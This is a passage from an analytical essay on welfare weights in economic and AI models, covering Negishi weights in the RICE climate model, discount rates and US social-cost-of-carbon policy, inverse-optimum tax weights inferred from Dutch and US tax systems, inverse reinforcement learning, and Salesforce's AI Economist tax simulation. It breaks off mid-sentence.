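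Defenders of the weights argue on practical grounds that rich countries will not hand over half their income, so a model that recommends this is useless to climate negotiators. Stanton quotes Klaus Keller and colleagues, who wrote in 2003 that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". The weights also lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts global emissions at the lowest monetary cost.

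Stanton replies that redistribution between countries already happens, on a modest scale, through grants, cheap loans and debt relief. She also points out that modellers apply the test of political realism unevenly, since they often recommend emissions cuts that go beyond today's technology. Her main complaint is that modellers are not open about the weights. Technical descriptions usually say that the weights equalise the "shadow price of capital" across regions, and few ministers or campaigners would recognise this as a decision about whose welfare counts. They receive a policy labelled "optimal" without learning that it is optimal only if redistribution is impossible.

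She also finds that the models apply one principle inconsistently. When they compare the present with a richer future, they treat a dollar as worth less to richer people, which makes preventing future damage look less urgent. They do not apply this principle when they compare rich and poor regions today, where it would favour the poor.

Lang's approach answers the practical defence better than Stanton's examples of foreign aid do. A modeller who believes that large transfers will not happen can add a rule that forbids them and still weight everyone equally. The program then finds the best climate policy without transfers. The Negishi procedure instead prevents transfers by changing how much each person's welfare counts, even though political feasibility concerns only what governments can do.

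The market defence has a technical weakness too. Negishi gave each person a single fixed weight, while RICE recalculates its weights in every period. Lang cites work by Francis Dennig, Johannes Emmerling, David Anthoff and others showing that the changing weights distort how regions trade off present and future consumption. The result is not efficient even in the economists' limited sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

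### What equal weights do to the carbon price

Lang ran RICE with Negishi weights and with equal weights, and ruled out transfers between regions in both cases. Some equal-weight runs used a single world carbon price, and others let prices differ between regions. Lang also tried two values of ρ, the rate at which the model discounts later people's utility. The carbon prices are for 2025, in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

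| Weights and type of price | Price at ρ = 1.5% | Peak warming | Price at ρ = 0.1% | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi, one world price | 25 | 3.00°C | 100 | 1.84°C |
| Equal, one world price | 29 | 2.93°C | 121 | 1.73°C |
| Equal, regional prices | 5 (Africa) to 338 (US) | 2.60°C | 23 (Africa) to over 638 (Japan, EU) | 1.59°C |

At the higher ρ, equal weights raise the single world price by about 15% and lower total emissions by about 5%. When prices can differ between regions, emissions fall by 21%, because the extra cuts in rich and middle-income regions outweigh the increases in the three poorest. The change in ρ has a larger effect than the change in weights, since it quadruples the Negishi price.

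With regional carbon prices, factories might move to wherever carbon is cheap. Lang suggests that border charges or binding national limits could prevent this, and notes that carbon prices already differ widely between countries. Rich regions also lose on balance over the whole period, though Lang finds that after 2150 every region consumes more than it would under Negishi weights.

Equal weights do not always produce a higher carbon price. Lang calculated which world price each region would choose if only its own welfare counted. For 2025, Africa would choose 64 dollars, the European Union 63, the United States 30, China 13 and Russia 7. Africa's choice would limit warming to 2.4°C, while Russia's would allow almost 4°C. The weights work rather like a voting system. Under some simplifying assumptions, Lang shows that Negishi weights average these preferred prices by the size of each economy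 ("one dollar, one vote"), while equal weights average them approximately by population.

Suppose the rich region in the earlier example prefers 30 dollars, and the poor region prefers 64 dollars and has four times as many people. Counting dollars gives a price of about 36 dollars, and counting people gives about 57. If the poor region preferred 10 dollars instead, counting people would give a lower price than counting dollars.

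In RICE, the result depends almost entirely on Africa, which has the fastest-growing population and the largest climate damage relative to its economy. When Lang removed Africa from the equal-weight score, peak warming returned to 3.00°C, the Negishi figure. The same happened when Lang kept Africa in the score but gave it the American damage function, the formula that turns warming into lost output. Any doubt about RICE's estimate of African damage therefore applies to the 15% as well. Lang used only one model and recommends repeating the test with others.

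### Counting later generations

Economists usually compare money at different dates with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses count for less than present ones. The British mathematician Frank Ramsey supplied the standard formula in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term ρ gives people less weight because they live later. ηg discounts their money because they will probably be richer, so a dollar will add less to their well-being. If economists expected later generations to be poorer, *g* would be negative and ηg would make future losses count for more.

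The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern prepared for the British government in 2006. Stern called for fast and deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended a slower start. The last column of the table shows what a $1,000 loss 100 years from now is worth today.

| | ρ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
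| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $5 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's ρ | 0.1% | 2 | 2.0% | 4.1% | $18 |

Preventing that loss is worth up to 249 dollars now on Stern's figures, but only up to 5 dollars on Nordhaus's. The last row shows that ρ, the part of the dispute that philosophers discuss most, accounts for less than half of the gap in rates. Much of the rest comes from η. A person who cares a great deal about the gap between rich and poor will choose a high η, and will therefore do less for future generations if those generations are likely to be rich.

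Stern thought it wrong to value people less for being born later, and discounted their welfare only for the small chance that humanity would not survive. Nordhaus wanted a discount rate that matched the returns people earn on investments. If 5 dollars invested today would grow to more than 1,000 in a century, spending 200 dollars on abatement to prevent a loss of 1,000 looks like a poor way to help people living then. But this argument holds only if someone makes the investment and gives the proceeds to those who suffer the damage. Stanton quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who made a similar objection to all arguments from possible compensation. He considered them redundant when the losers receive the money and unconvincing when they do not. Stanton adds that people's impatience about their own lives is poor evidence of what they owe to others.

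The regional weights and the discount rate also interact. Suppose consumption in both regions of the earlier example grows by 2% a year, with logarithmic utility and ρ at 1.5%. In 75 years the average person in the poor region will have about 11,000 dollars, still far less than the 50,000 that the average person in the rich region has today. With equal weights, preventing one dollar of damage to the future poor person justifies the rich person giving up 1.48 dollars now. With Negishi weights like RICE's, it justifies giving up only 7 cents. The Negishi-weighted model discounts the future person's money because she will be richer than her grandparents, but it doesn't adjust for her being poorer than the people who would pay to protect her.

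### The official price of a tonne of carbon

American agencies have used such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The figure lets an agency compare a rule's climate benefit with its cost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using it after a 2008 court ruling on vehicle fuel efficiency, and the Obama administration set up a working group to produce consistent estimates.

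| Estimate | Whose losses count | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama working group, 2010 | The world's | 2.5% | 50 |
| Trump EPA, 2019 | The United States' | 3% | 8 |
| Trump EPA, 2019 | The United States' | 7% | 1 |
| Biden working group, 2021 | The world's | 2.5% | 89 |
| Biden EPA, 2023 | The world's | 2.5% | 140 |
| Biden EPA, 2023 | The world's | 1.5% | 380 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because they use dollars from different years and all the figures except those from 2019 are for emissions in 2030. The differences are still far too large for inflation to explain. A rule that prevented a million tonnes of emissions at a cost of 60 million dollars would have passed a cost-benefit test using the 2021 figure and failed using either 2019 figure.

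Two of the changes in 2019 were choices about whose losses count. Limiting the estimate to the United States gave people elsewhere a weight of zero, and the 7% discount rate gave people a century from now a weight of almost zero. Supporters of a global figure argued that damage abroad also affects Americans and that American cuts may encourage other countries to make their own. Opponents doubted that other countries would fully reciprocate. The wider question of whether policy should serve one nation or the world belongs with the proposals for choosing an objective.

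New research also raised the estimate at a 2.5% discount rate from 89 to 140 dollars between 2021 and 2023, in constant dollars and for the same year of emissions. The EPA's lower discount rates then brought the top of its range to 380 dollars. The total increase was therefore partly scientific and partly political.

### Circular A-4 and its withdrawal

Much of this argument was over Circular A-4, in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. In the 2003 version, OMB set default discount rates of 3% and 7% and told agencies to focus on effects within the United States. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3% rate represented how the public values the future against the present, and the 7% rate represented the average pre-tax return on private capital.

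The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. The new version used a 2% discount rate for long-term effects and recommended global estimates of climate damage. At 2%, a loss of 1,000 dollars in 100 years is worth 138 dollars today, compared with 52 at 3% and about 1 at 7%. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the draft had proposed 1.7% and that the final text kept a recommendation on distributional weighting. Distributional weighting counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person, the opposite of what Negishi weights do.

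Bergeson and Hutton report that the administration said it had estimated the revised rate in almost the same way as in 2003, with newer data. However, in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, one of the nine experts whom the government consulted writes that most of the nine thought the updates on discounting, distribution and geographic scope were ill-advised in fundamental respects.

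Soon after returning to office, President Trump issued an order on deregulation that instructed the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 one, which it did on 12 February 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* cites experts who raised a legal objection under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act. The White House list of budget-office memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026, so the 2003 rates still appear to be in force.

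They now hardly matter for carbon. Another order in January 2025 disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. In May, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law requires, to look at domestic effects unless the law demands more, and not to put a dollar value on emissions even where they must count the tonnes. He expected that agencies would need a dollar value in "few to none" of their decisions. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reports that the guidance revoked a figure of $190 a tonne.

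Clark argued that the uncertainties, from future population growth to the right discount rate, were too great and that a dollar figure would mislead the public. The range from 1 to 380 dollars partly supports this argument. But if an agency counts a rule's costs in dollars and leaves out its climate benefit, it is in effect pricing emissions at zero, an estimate less plausible than most of those in the table. Michael Greenstone, the University of Chicago economist who helped bring the measure into federal policy, told Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide decisions.

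The EPA has since extended the method to ordinary air pollution. In January 2026, Hirji reported in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, while it still counted what the rules cost industry. An EPA spokesperson said this did not mean the agency gave no value to health. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under Biden, replied that the agency could have published a range of estimates to show the uncertainty, as it had before.

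In February 2026 the agency also repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding had been the legal basis for federal climate rules under the Clean Air Act, according to Manski's *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026). The EPA estimates that ending the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles will save Americans money, while Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that it will cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years.

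These reversals at least happened in public. The government published the discount rates and geographic scope, so voters could find out which administration had chosen which number, and it took comments on the 2023 draft. Negishi weights have influenced academic models, but hardly anyone outside the field knows they exist, so few voters have an opinion of them.

### Keeping the objectives apart

Some researchers try to avoid settling on a single discount rate. Manski describes work with Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad in which they take the whole range of rates in the literature and choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice would have been. Suppose a sea wall costs 100 dollars today and prevents the loss of 1,000 dollars in 100 years. The regret from not building it is 149 dollars if Stern's rate is right, and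 the regret from building it is 95 dollars if Nordhaus's rate is right. A planner following this rule would therefore build the wall, and would do so at any cost up to about 127 dollars.

This is a reasonable way to act when nobody can settle the argument, but it shifts the political dispute to where the range should begin and end. If someone persuades the researchers to include a rate of zero, the wall becomes worth building at a cost of up to about 500 dollars. The model that Manski and his co-authors used also measured welfare by total world output, so it ignored who received it, as Manski acknowledges.

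JUSTICE, a modelling framework from Delft University of Technology, goes further by keeping several objectives separate. It combines an integrated assessment model with reinforcement learning programs that represent different policy actors. The framework produces a set of policies rather than a single optimum. A policy stays in the set unless another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. This gives politicians something similar to what Neurath wanted from his planning office. They can see how much economic output they would give up for less warming, or for a fairer division of the costs, before anyone decides how much each objective matters.

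The researchers still have to choose the objectives, and each objective can itself be a sum across regions. World economic output, for example, counts a dollar equally everywhere, so a policy that raises output while making the poorest region poorer can stay in the set of policies. Including a measure of inequality as an objective would reveal the problem, but only for the groups that the model distinguishes.

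RICE-N, which researchers at Salesforce and the Montreal institute Mila published in 2022, applies reinforcement learning to climate negotiations. It turns RICE's regions into separate learning programs that trade, set tariffs and bargain over emissions, each with a reward based on its own people's welfare. Its designers use it to test which negotiating rules lead to cooperation. The model does not need Negishi weights because no central planner adds up the regions' welfare. However, a rich region can still use tariffs to pressure a poor one that needs its market.

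The learning programs learn only from a simulation that their designers built from RICE, including its assumptions about climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the falling value of extra consumption. Lang's experiment with African damage suggests how much these assumptions could matter. If the damage formula understates the harm to Africa, the program that negotiates for Africa will learn to accept too little, and more training will make it better at reaching the wrong agreement. The programs' rewards come from the same formula, so they would not reveal the mistake. The designers would find it by checking the damage estimates against evidence from Africa.

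## Inferring a government's priorities from its taxes

Climate modellers who choose welfare weights, like planners who choose the value of a tractor, face the complaint that nobody gave them the authority. Using AI to infer the priorities from what governments have already done might avoid this complaint. Every tax law takes more from some people than from others, so a program could perhaps infer from enough tax laws how much the lawmakers cared about each group. Economists had a method for this long before anyone thought of using AI. Christiansen and Jansen tried an early version on Norway's indirect taxes in 1978, and François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro later pioneered the modern version for income taxes.

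### From a tax rate to a welfare weight

In the inverse-optimum method, economists assume that the existing tax system is the best one by the government's own standards, then solve for the welfare weights that would make it so. Economists usually work in the other direction, from chosen weights to the best tax, as in Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is a baseline for the AI Economist, a program that learns tax policy.

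For people with the highest incomes, and leaving out some smaller effects, the answer is

g = 1 − a × e × t/(1 − t)

Here *g* is the welfare weight on top earners, on a scale where a euro of public money counts as 1. The top tax rate, *t*, is the share the government takes of each extra euro they earn. The elasticity of taxable income, *e*, is how strongly their reported income responds to tax. If *e* is 0.25, they report 0.25% less income when the share they keep falls by 1%. Finally, *a* describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. When *a* is 2, people who earn more than 100,000 euros earn 200,000 on average, and when *a* is 3, they average 150,000.

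Suppose *a* is 2 and the government taxes income above 100,000 euros at 50%. The average top earner makes 200,000 euros, so raising the rate to 51% would cost her 1,000 euros more in tax if she changed nothing. But the share she keeps of each extra euro would fall from 50 cents to 49, a drop of 2%. If *e* is 0.25, she would report 0.5% less income, or 1,000 euros less, and the treasury would lose the 500 euros of tax on it. She would be about 1,000 euros worse off, and the treasury would gain 500 euros overall. The government would therefore raise the rate if it valued a euro of hers at less than half a euro of revenue, and cut the rate if it valued her euro at more than that. If 50% is the government's ideal rate, her weight must be 0.5.

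If *e* is 0.5, she reports 2,000 euros less, the treasury loses 1,000, and the increase raises nothing. The treasury is already collecting the most it can from her. A government that chooses this rate on purpose must put no value on her money, so her weight is 0.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Weight on the rich inferred from a 50% rate | Top rate that fits a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
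| 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 25% |

The same tax law therefore implies either moderate concern for the rich or none, depending on the elasticity, which economists dispute. At an elasticity of 0.75, the weight on the rich is negative, which would mean that the government counts harm to them as a benefit. Cutting their taxes would then leave both them and the treasury better off, so it seems more likely that the government has made a mistake or believes the elasticity is lower.

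Better research on *e* would not fully solve this problem, because the weight depends on what lawmakers believed about *e* when they set the rate. They may have been wrong, disagreed with one another, or never heard of the elasticity.

### Four Dutch manifestos

The Netherlands offers unusually good evidence of what politicians believed. Before every national election since 1986, the CPB, a non-partisan economic research bureau, has calculated the effects of the parties' plans. The major parties voluntarily send it detailed proposals on taxes and benefits, and they use its figures in election debates and coalition talks. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) applies the inverse-optimum method to these proposals, using the bureau's estimates of how people respond to taxes.

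They chose four parties that ran in the 2002 election and calculated how each party's plan would affect a sample of 29,229 employees. For each income, they worked out the effective marginal tax rate, which is the share of an extra euro a person loses through higher taxes and lower subsidies. They then solved for the weights on each income group that would make each plan the party's ideal. They call these political weights because a party may favour a group to win its votes or to please a future coalition partner.

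| Party | Some of its proposals | Change in the weights | Departure from existing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party (left) | Higher tax rates, 72% on the highest incomes, benefits up by 5% | Up for people without work and near the middle, down for the rich | 14% |
| Labour (centre-left) | Withdrawing tax credits from better-paid workers | Down for the rich | 3% |
| Christian Democrats (centre-right) | Income-dependent help with health costs and children | Down for the middle | 5% |
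| Conservative Liberals (right) | Cutting the top rate by 3 percentage points | Up for the rich | 2% |

Left and right differed in the expected directions, and every party gave the poor more weight than the rich. However, all four gave the most weight to people with middle incomes, more than to the working poor. The weights on the rich were close to zero, and in the existing tax system they were slightly negative. Jacobs and colleagues also found a strong status quo bias, meaning the parties' weights stayed close to those in existing law, although the parties had campaigned as if they disagreed sharply.

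The last column of the table somewhat exaggerates this closeness because squaring makes small differences look smaller. Jacobs and colleagues calculated it by squaring each party's differences from the existing weights and comparing them with the variance of those weights across incomes. Without squaring, the Socialist Party's typical difference is more than a third of the typical spread in the existing weights, and the Conservative Liberals' is about an eighth.

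The method gives people in the middle a high weight because it assumes that a government which accepts a high cost to leave a group more money must care a great deal about that group. Dutch marginal tax rates rise up to about the middle of the income range, where the state withdraws rent and child subsidies. If the government gives an extra euro to people at one of these incomes, some people who earn slightly more will reduce their earnings to qualify. The treasury then loses the tax on those earnings, so the extra euro costs it more than a euro.

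This result held when the researchers raised and lowered all the elasticities by half, but the negative weights on the rich disappeared with the lower elasticities. For example, the Socialist Party proposed a 72% rate on income above 213,358 euros. With *a* at about 3.16 in the Netherlands, the simple formula puts the party's weight on people with such incomes at about −1 if *e* is 0.25, the study's main estimate, and about 0 if *e* is half that. A party that doubted the bureau's estimate could therefore have proposed the same rate to raise as much money as possible, without any wish to harm the rich.

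It is less clear that the weights show what the parties wanted. The Socialist Party proposed a tax credit for people who earn slightly more than the minimum wage, to be withdrawn as their wages rose. Withdrawing it raised marginal rates around 25,000 euros, so the party's priorities appeared under this method to have moved further towards the middle, even though the credit looks like help for the working poor. The party also planned to end a child subsidy at an income of 90,000 euros, which produced a sudden rise and fall in the weights around that figure. The drafters probably chose 90,000 because it is a round number, but taken literally, the weights imply that the party cared far more about families earning slightly less than that than about families earning slightly more.

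Jacobs and colleagues think electoral politics best explains why middle earners are favoured, because most voters are middle earners. They also consider other explanations that would make the method's results misleading. Politicians who think work gives people dignity may keep taxes on low wages down, and the method then underestimates how much they value the poor. Politicians may also confuse marginal tax rates with average ones, as voters do, in which case their plans are poor evidence of their aims. The bureau's published figures could have contributed to such errors, since the costs it listed for each proposal left out any change in how much people would work or earn.

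### What redistribution costs in the United States

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, calculated weights for the United States from all the income tax returns filed for 2012. The weights fall from about 1.15 for people with the lowest incomes to about 0.65 for those with the highest, with a slight rise in the top 1%. A government would therefore choose this tax system if it thought a dollar for the poorest was worth about 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the richest.

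Hendren describes the weights as what it costs the government to give each group one more dollar, not as a moral view that Americans hold. A tax cut that gives a high earner a dollar costs about 65 cents, because high earners respond by reporting more income, on which they pay tax. Giving low earners an extra dollar through the earned income tax credit, a payment that tops up low wages, costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive more of the credit.

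On this reading, analysts can use the weights to test other policies. Suppose a new bus service is worth 10 million dollars to poor households and costs rich households 15 million. The benefit counts as 11.5 million and the cost as 9.75 million, so the service passes. If it cost the rich 20 million, the cost would count as 13 million and the service would fail. The government could instead give the poor the same benefit through the tax system and take less from the rich. This alternative helps the poor only if the government actually makes the payment, as with Nordhaus's investments for future generations.

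Hendren also used the weights to measure economic growth. Average household income, after federal taxes and adjusted for inflation, grew by about 18,300 dollars between 1979 and 2012. He values that gain at only about 15,000 dollars, because much of it went to the rich and sharing it more evenly through taxes would have reduced the total.

All these figures depend on the elasticities. Hendren's main estimate for top earners is 0.3. An elasticity of 0.1 would make their weight about 0.88, and 0.5 would make it about 0.42. The weights also depend on the shape of the income distribution, which is not a moral choice by the current government. The value of *a* is about 1.5 in the United States and about 3.16 in the Netherlands. If both countries had a top rate of 50% and an elasticity of 0.25, the American rich would have a weight of 0.63 and the Dutch rich only 0.21. Hendren warns that the weights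 would change if the economy or the tax system changed, and that weights from one country may not suit another. They are therefore a poor fixed measure of what a society values.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Computer scientists have a similar method, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. The inverse version starts with examples of behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain them. This is useful when people can do something well but cannot write down what makes it good. A program could use examples of careful driving to infer how drivers balance speed against safety.

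It is difficult to infer what people want from what they do because people make mistakes. A woman who takes the slower of two roads to work may enjoy the view, or she may wrongly think that road is faster. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the product of a hidden reward, which is what the person wants, and a hidden planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including habits, false beliefs and lapses of attention. They prove that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

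The proof is that, for any behaviour, one can imagine a planner that produces it regardless of the reward, so the behaviour carries no information about what the person wants. More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the program knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Several explanations predict the woman's route perfectly. She may act purely from routine and want nothing, she may want precisely what she does at every moment, or she may want the opposite of what she appears to want and choose the worst option every time.

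When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. They argue that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because they require little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account of someone's wants and weaknesses is longer, and it has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. This argument is less certain than the proof about rewards and planners, because program length depends on the programming language, and they make the case only for languages they consider reasonable.

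A program that acts on the wrong explanation could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about programs that know nothing reliable about the true reward. Whatever such a program does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

In practice, programs avoid this by making assumptions, often that people usually choose the better option and that their errors are random. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if someone makes the same mistake every day, the program will treat it as a preference. The inverse-optimum method assumes no mistakes at all, which is why it can give a single number for each group. *Occam's razor* describes such assumptions as normative, because observation alone cannot establish them. The argument is a version of David Hume's point that facts about what people do never settle what they ought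 to do. A later theoretical paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), concludes that researchers will never realistically eliminate the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow tasks.

People infer one another's aims every day and are often right, which can make the theorem seem too strong. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can do this, and conclude that they must share many assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Developers might be able to build those assumptions into a program. That could work for a driver who misses her exit, because almost everyone would agree that she did not want to. It is less promising for politics. A socialist may regard a low inheritance tax as a failure of democracy while a conservative regards it as a good decision by parliament, so a developer who tells the program which laws are mistakes would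 have to take a side.

### What a tax loophole reveals

A country might tax top salaries at 50% but let the owners of private companies take part of their pay as capital gains, taxed at 20%. If *a* is 2 and *e* is 0.25 for both groups, the formula gives salaried top earners a weight of 0.5 and the owners a weight of 0.88. A program using the formula would infer that the government values money considerably more when it goes to company owners than when it goes to salaried top earners such as surgeons.

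Parliament may have introduced the lower rate deliberately, to encourage people to start companies. Even then, 0.88 would not show how much lawmakers cared about owners, because they may have been thinking of the jobs that new companies would create. Or the rule may be a compromise that one coalition party accepted in return for higher child benefit. The tax code would then reflect a bargain between two sets of priorities, and it may be that no member of parliament holds the average of the two.

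The drafters may also have written the rule for people who sell a family business after forty years, without noticing that consultants could set up companies and use it too. Or a lobby may have supplied the wording, in which case the 0.88 measures the lobby's influence. If the finance ministry later asks the program to design an inheritance tax that follows the government's priorities, the tax should favour company owners if parliament chose the rule for their sake, but not if the rule was an oversight. The program cannot tell which is true from the text of the law or the tax returns, because they are the same in both cases.

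Officials could help the program interpret a tax rule by giving it the parliamentary debates, the drafters' notes and the register of lobbyists' meetings. They could also check whether parliament kept the rule after newspapers reported how consultants were using it. But politicians have reasons to describe a favour to a lobby as support for enterprise, and a parliament that leaves a loophole open may approve of it or may lack the votes to close it. Methods that assume errors are random are also poorly suited to lobbying, which can push policy in the same direction year after year. If an industry wins the same exemption in ten budgets in a row, a program using such a method would count the exemptions as ten pieces of evidence for a strong public priority.

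A loophole can even make a government look harsher towards the people who benefit from it. If top earners can relabel their pay, their taxable salaries respond more strongly to the 50% rate, so *e* is higher. If the loophole raises *e* from 0.25 to 0.5, the weight inferred from the salary tax falls from 0.5 to 0. Lawmakers would then seem to have stopped caring about the rich, even though the loophole lets them pay less tax.

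### How learned weights preserve the present order

A program that infers its weights from the existing tax system and then uses them to design the best tax system will recommend the existing one. In the example with a 50% rate, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.5, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives a weight of 0. Using either weight with its elasticity to calculate the best rate gives 50% again. The calculation cannot show that the rate is unfair, because the weights are derived by assuming that the rate is right. Negishi weights similarly preserve the existing distribution of income between regions.

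When officials apply the learned weights to something new, such as benefits, public transport or a carbon tax, whatever shaped the old tax law also affects the new decisions. If the middle class received favourable treatment in 2002 because every party wanted its votes, a program trained on that law would favour the middle class over the working poor when planning bus timetables.

The program's decisions can also become part of its training data. Suppose parliament sets the top rate at 50% when economists believe that *e* is 0.25. A program learns a weight of 0.5 on the rich and is allowed to adjust the rate. A few years later a new estimate puts *e* at 0.5, and the program cuts the rate to 33%, which is correct for a weight of 0.5. Then economists discover an error and return to the old estimate. If the program now learns the weights again from current law, it will treat the 33% rate as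 evidence of the government's priorities.

| Stage | Elasticity | Top rate | Weight on the rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament sets the rate | 0.25 | 50% | 0.5 |
| The program follows the new estimate | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 |
| The program learns again after the correction | 0.25 | 33% | 0.75 |

The weight on the rich has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, although no politician or voter has changed their mind. The program will now keep the 33% rate, while the original weight would have restored 50%. The error could also have raised taxes on the rich. Either way, the program treats a mistaken estimate as the government's priority, and each further decision based on that estimate would add to the evidence for it.

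Officials could prevent this drift by recording which decisions the program made and excluding them when they retrain it. They would also need to record the elasticity each decision relied on. The drift is harder to prevent when people make the final decision but usually follow the program's advice. If a minister approves nine recommendations out of ten, those nine decisions are legally hers, but they are weak evidence of what she would have chosen without the program.

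### The authority of enacted law

Despite these problems, inferred weights have one advantage over weights that an unelected economist or programmer might choose. They come from a tax law that was debated and passed by a parliament that voters elected and could remove. Hendren also observes that there is no consensus on the ethical judgements behind chosen weights, so conclusions that rest on them will not persuade people who judge differently. An official who compares two bus routes has to use some set of weights, and she can reasonably say that parliament's apparent priorities have a better claim than her own. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that governments use inferred weights in this way, to measure who gains and who loses when they compare a policy's costs and benefits.

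This is a good argument against analysts quietly using their own weights, but a weaker one for treating the inferred weights as the will of the people. Members of parliament vote on a whole budget, and they may support it for its school funding while disliking its taxes. They vote on rates and thresholds, and have probably never seen the weights. For example, the method attributes to the Dutch Socialist Party's manifesto the view that the middle class matters more than the working poor, and it is hard to believe the party would have endorsed that.

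Some parts of the law also have more authority than others. A top rate that the parties fought over in an election has far more authority than the combined effect of a rent subsidy and a child subsidy that different ministers introduced in different decades, though both affect the weights equally. A country's tax law is also poor evidence of how its people would weigh the interests of foreigners or later generations, who had no vote on it.

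Voters who dislike a 50% tax rate can also elect a parliament that repeals it. By then, however, weights that a program learned from that rate may be used in decisions about housing, transport and benefits, and repealing the tax would not remove them. The official with the two bus routes could reduce this risk by publishing the weights in plain terms, for example that a euro for a poor household counts as much as 1.77 euros for a rich one, and asking parliament whether it agrees. If it does, its approval would give the weights an authority that they could not get from being inferred from the tax code.

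## A machine that learns tax policy: the AI Economist

A program that infers welfare weights from existing tax law will tend to recommend the law it started from. Researchers at the software company Salesforce instead wrote the goal down as a formula, built a small artificial economy and had a program search for the tax rates that scored highest. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described the first version in *The AI Economist* (April 2020) and a fuller one in a paper with the same title (2021). The journal *Science Advances* published the work in 2022.

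The AI Economist uses a simulation because governments can rarely experiment with taxes, and because people's behaviour under old taxes is a poor guide to how they will respond to new ones. A simulation lets researchers try millions of tax schedules and see how the simulated workers react. But the results hold only for the simulated economy, and the researchers decide what that economy contains.

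### Wood, stone and houses

The artificial economy, Gather-Trade-Build, resembles a simple video game. Four or ten simulated workers move around a grid and collect wood and stone. A worker can sell these materials to another worker or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns 10 to 30 coins depending on the worker's building skill. Every action takes effort. Building a house counts as 2.1 units of labour, moving one square as 0.21 and placing an order to trade as 0.05.

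Each worker is a program that learns by reinforcement learning to maximise its own utility:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L

Here *C* is the number of coins the worker holds, *L* is the labour it has done so far, and η has the same role as in the climate models. The researchers set η at 0.23, so the value of an extra coin falls slowly as a worker gets richer. An extra coin is worth 59% as much to a worker with ten times as many coins.

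The workers with little building skill learned to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, though nobody had programmed any of them to take up particular jobs.

A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner, a separate program, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. Like a real government, the planner can observe incomes but not skill, so it cannot tax people on what they could have earned.

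However, the designers gave the planner no way to pay the poorest worker more than the richest, fund a school or tax inherited wealth.

### Training the workers and the planner together

The training has two levels. At the inner level, the workers learn how to earn under the current taxes, and at the outer level, the planner learns which taxes produce the highest score once the workers have adapted. This is difficult because each side's learning changes the conditions the other is learning under. If the planner raises the top rate while the best builder is still learning to build, it may treat the effects of the builder's inexperience as a response to the tax.

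Early in training, a worker that tries actions at random may also learn that doing nothing is best, because almost every action takes effort and few earn coins. Heavy taxes would make this more likely.

The researchers therefore introduced the difficulties gradually. The workers first learned in an economy without taxes, in which the cost of labour started low and rose. They then trained for another billion steps with taxes. At first the planner could set rates no higher than 10%, and the researchers raised this limit over 27 million steps. Early in this phase, the researchers also made the planner choose almost at random by rewarding it for varied choices (entropy regularisation), so the workers faced many tax schedules and learned to respond to each before the planner began to optimise.

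Zheng and colleagues checked the method in a simpler economy where economists already know the best tax rates. A hundred workers each chose once how much to work, with no trade between them. The planner's tax rates nearly matched those from the standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. This is good evidence that the training can find the best taxes for a given objective and economy, but not that Gather-Trade-Build behaves like a real economy.

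### Equality times productivity

The researchers trained planners on two different objectives. The first is

score = equality × productivity

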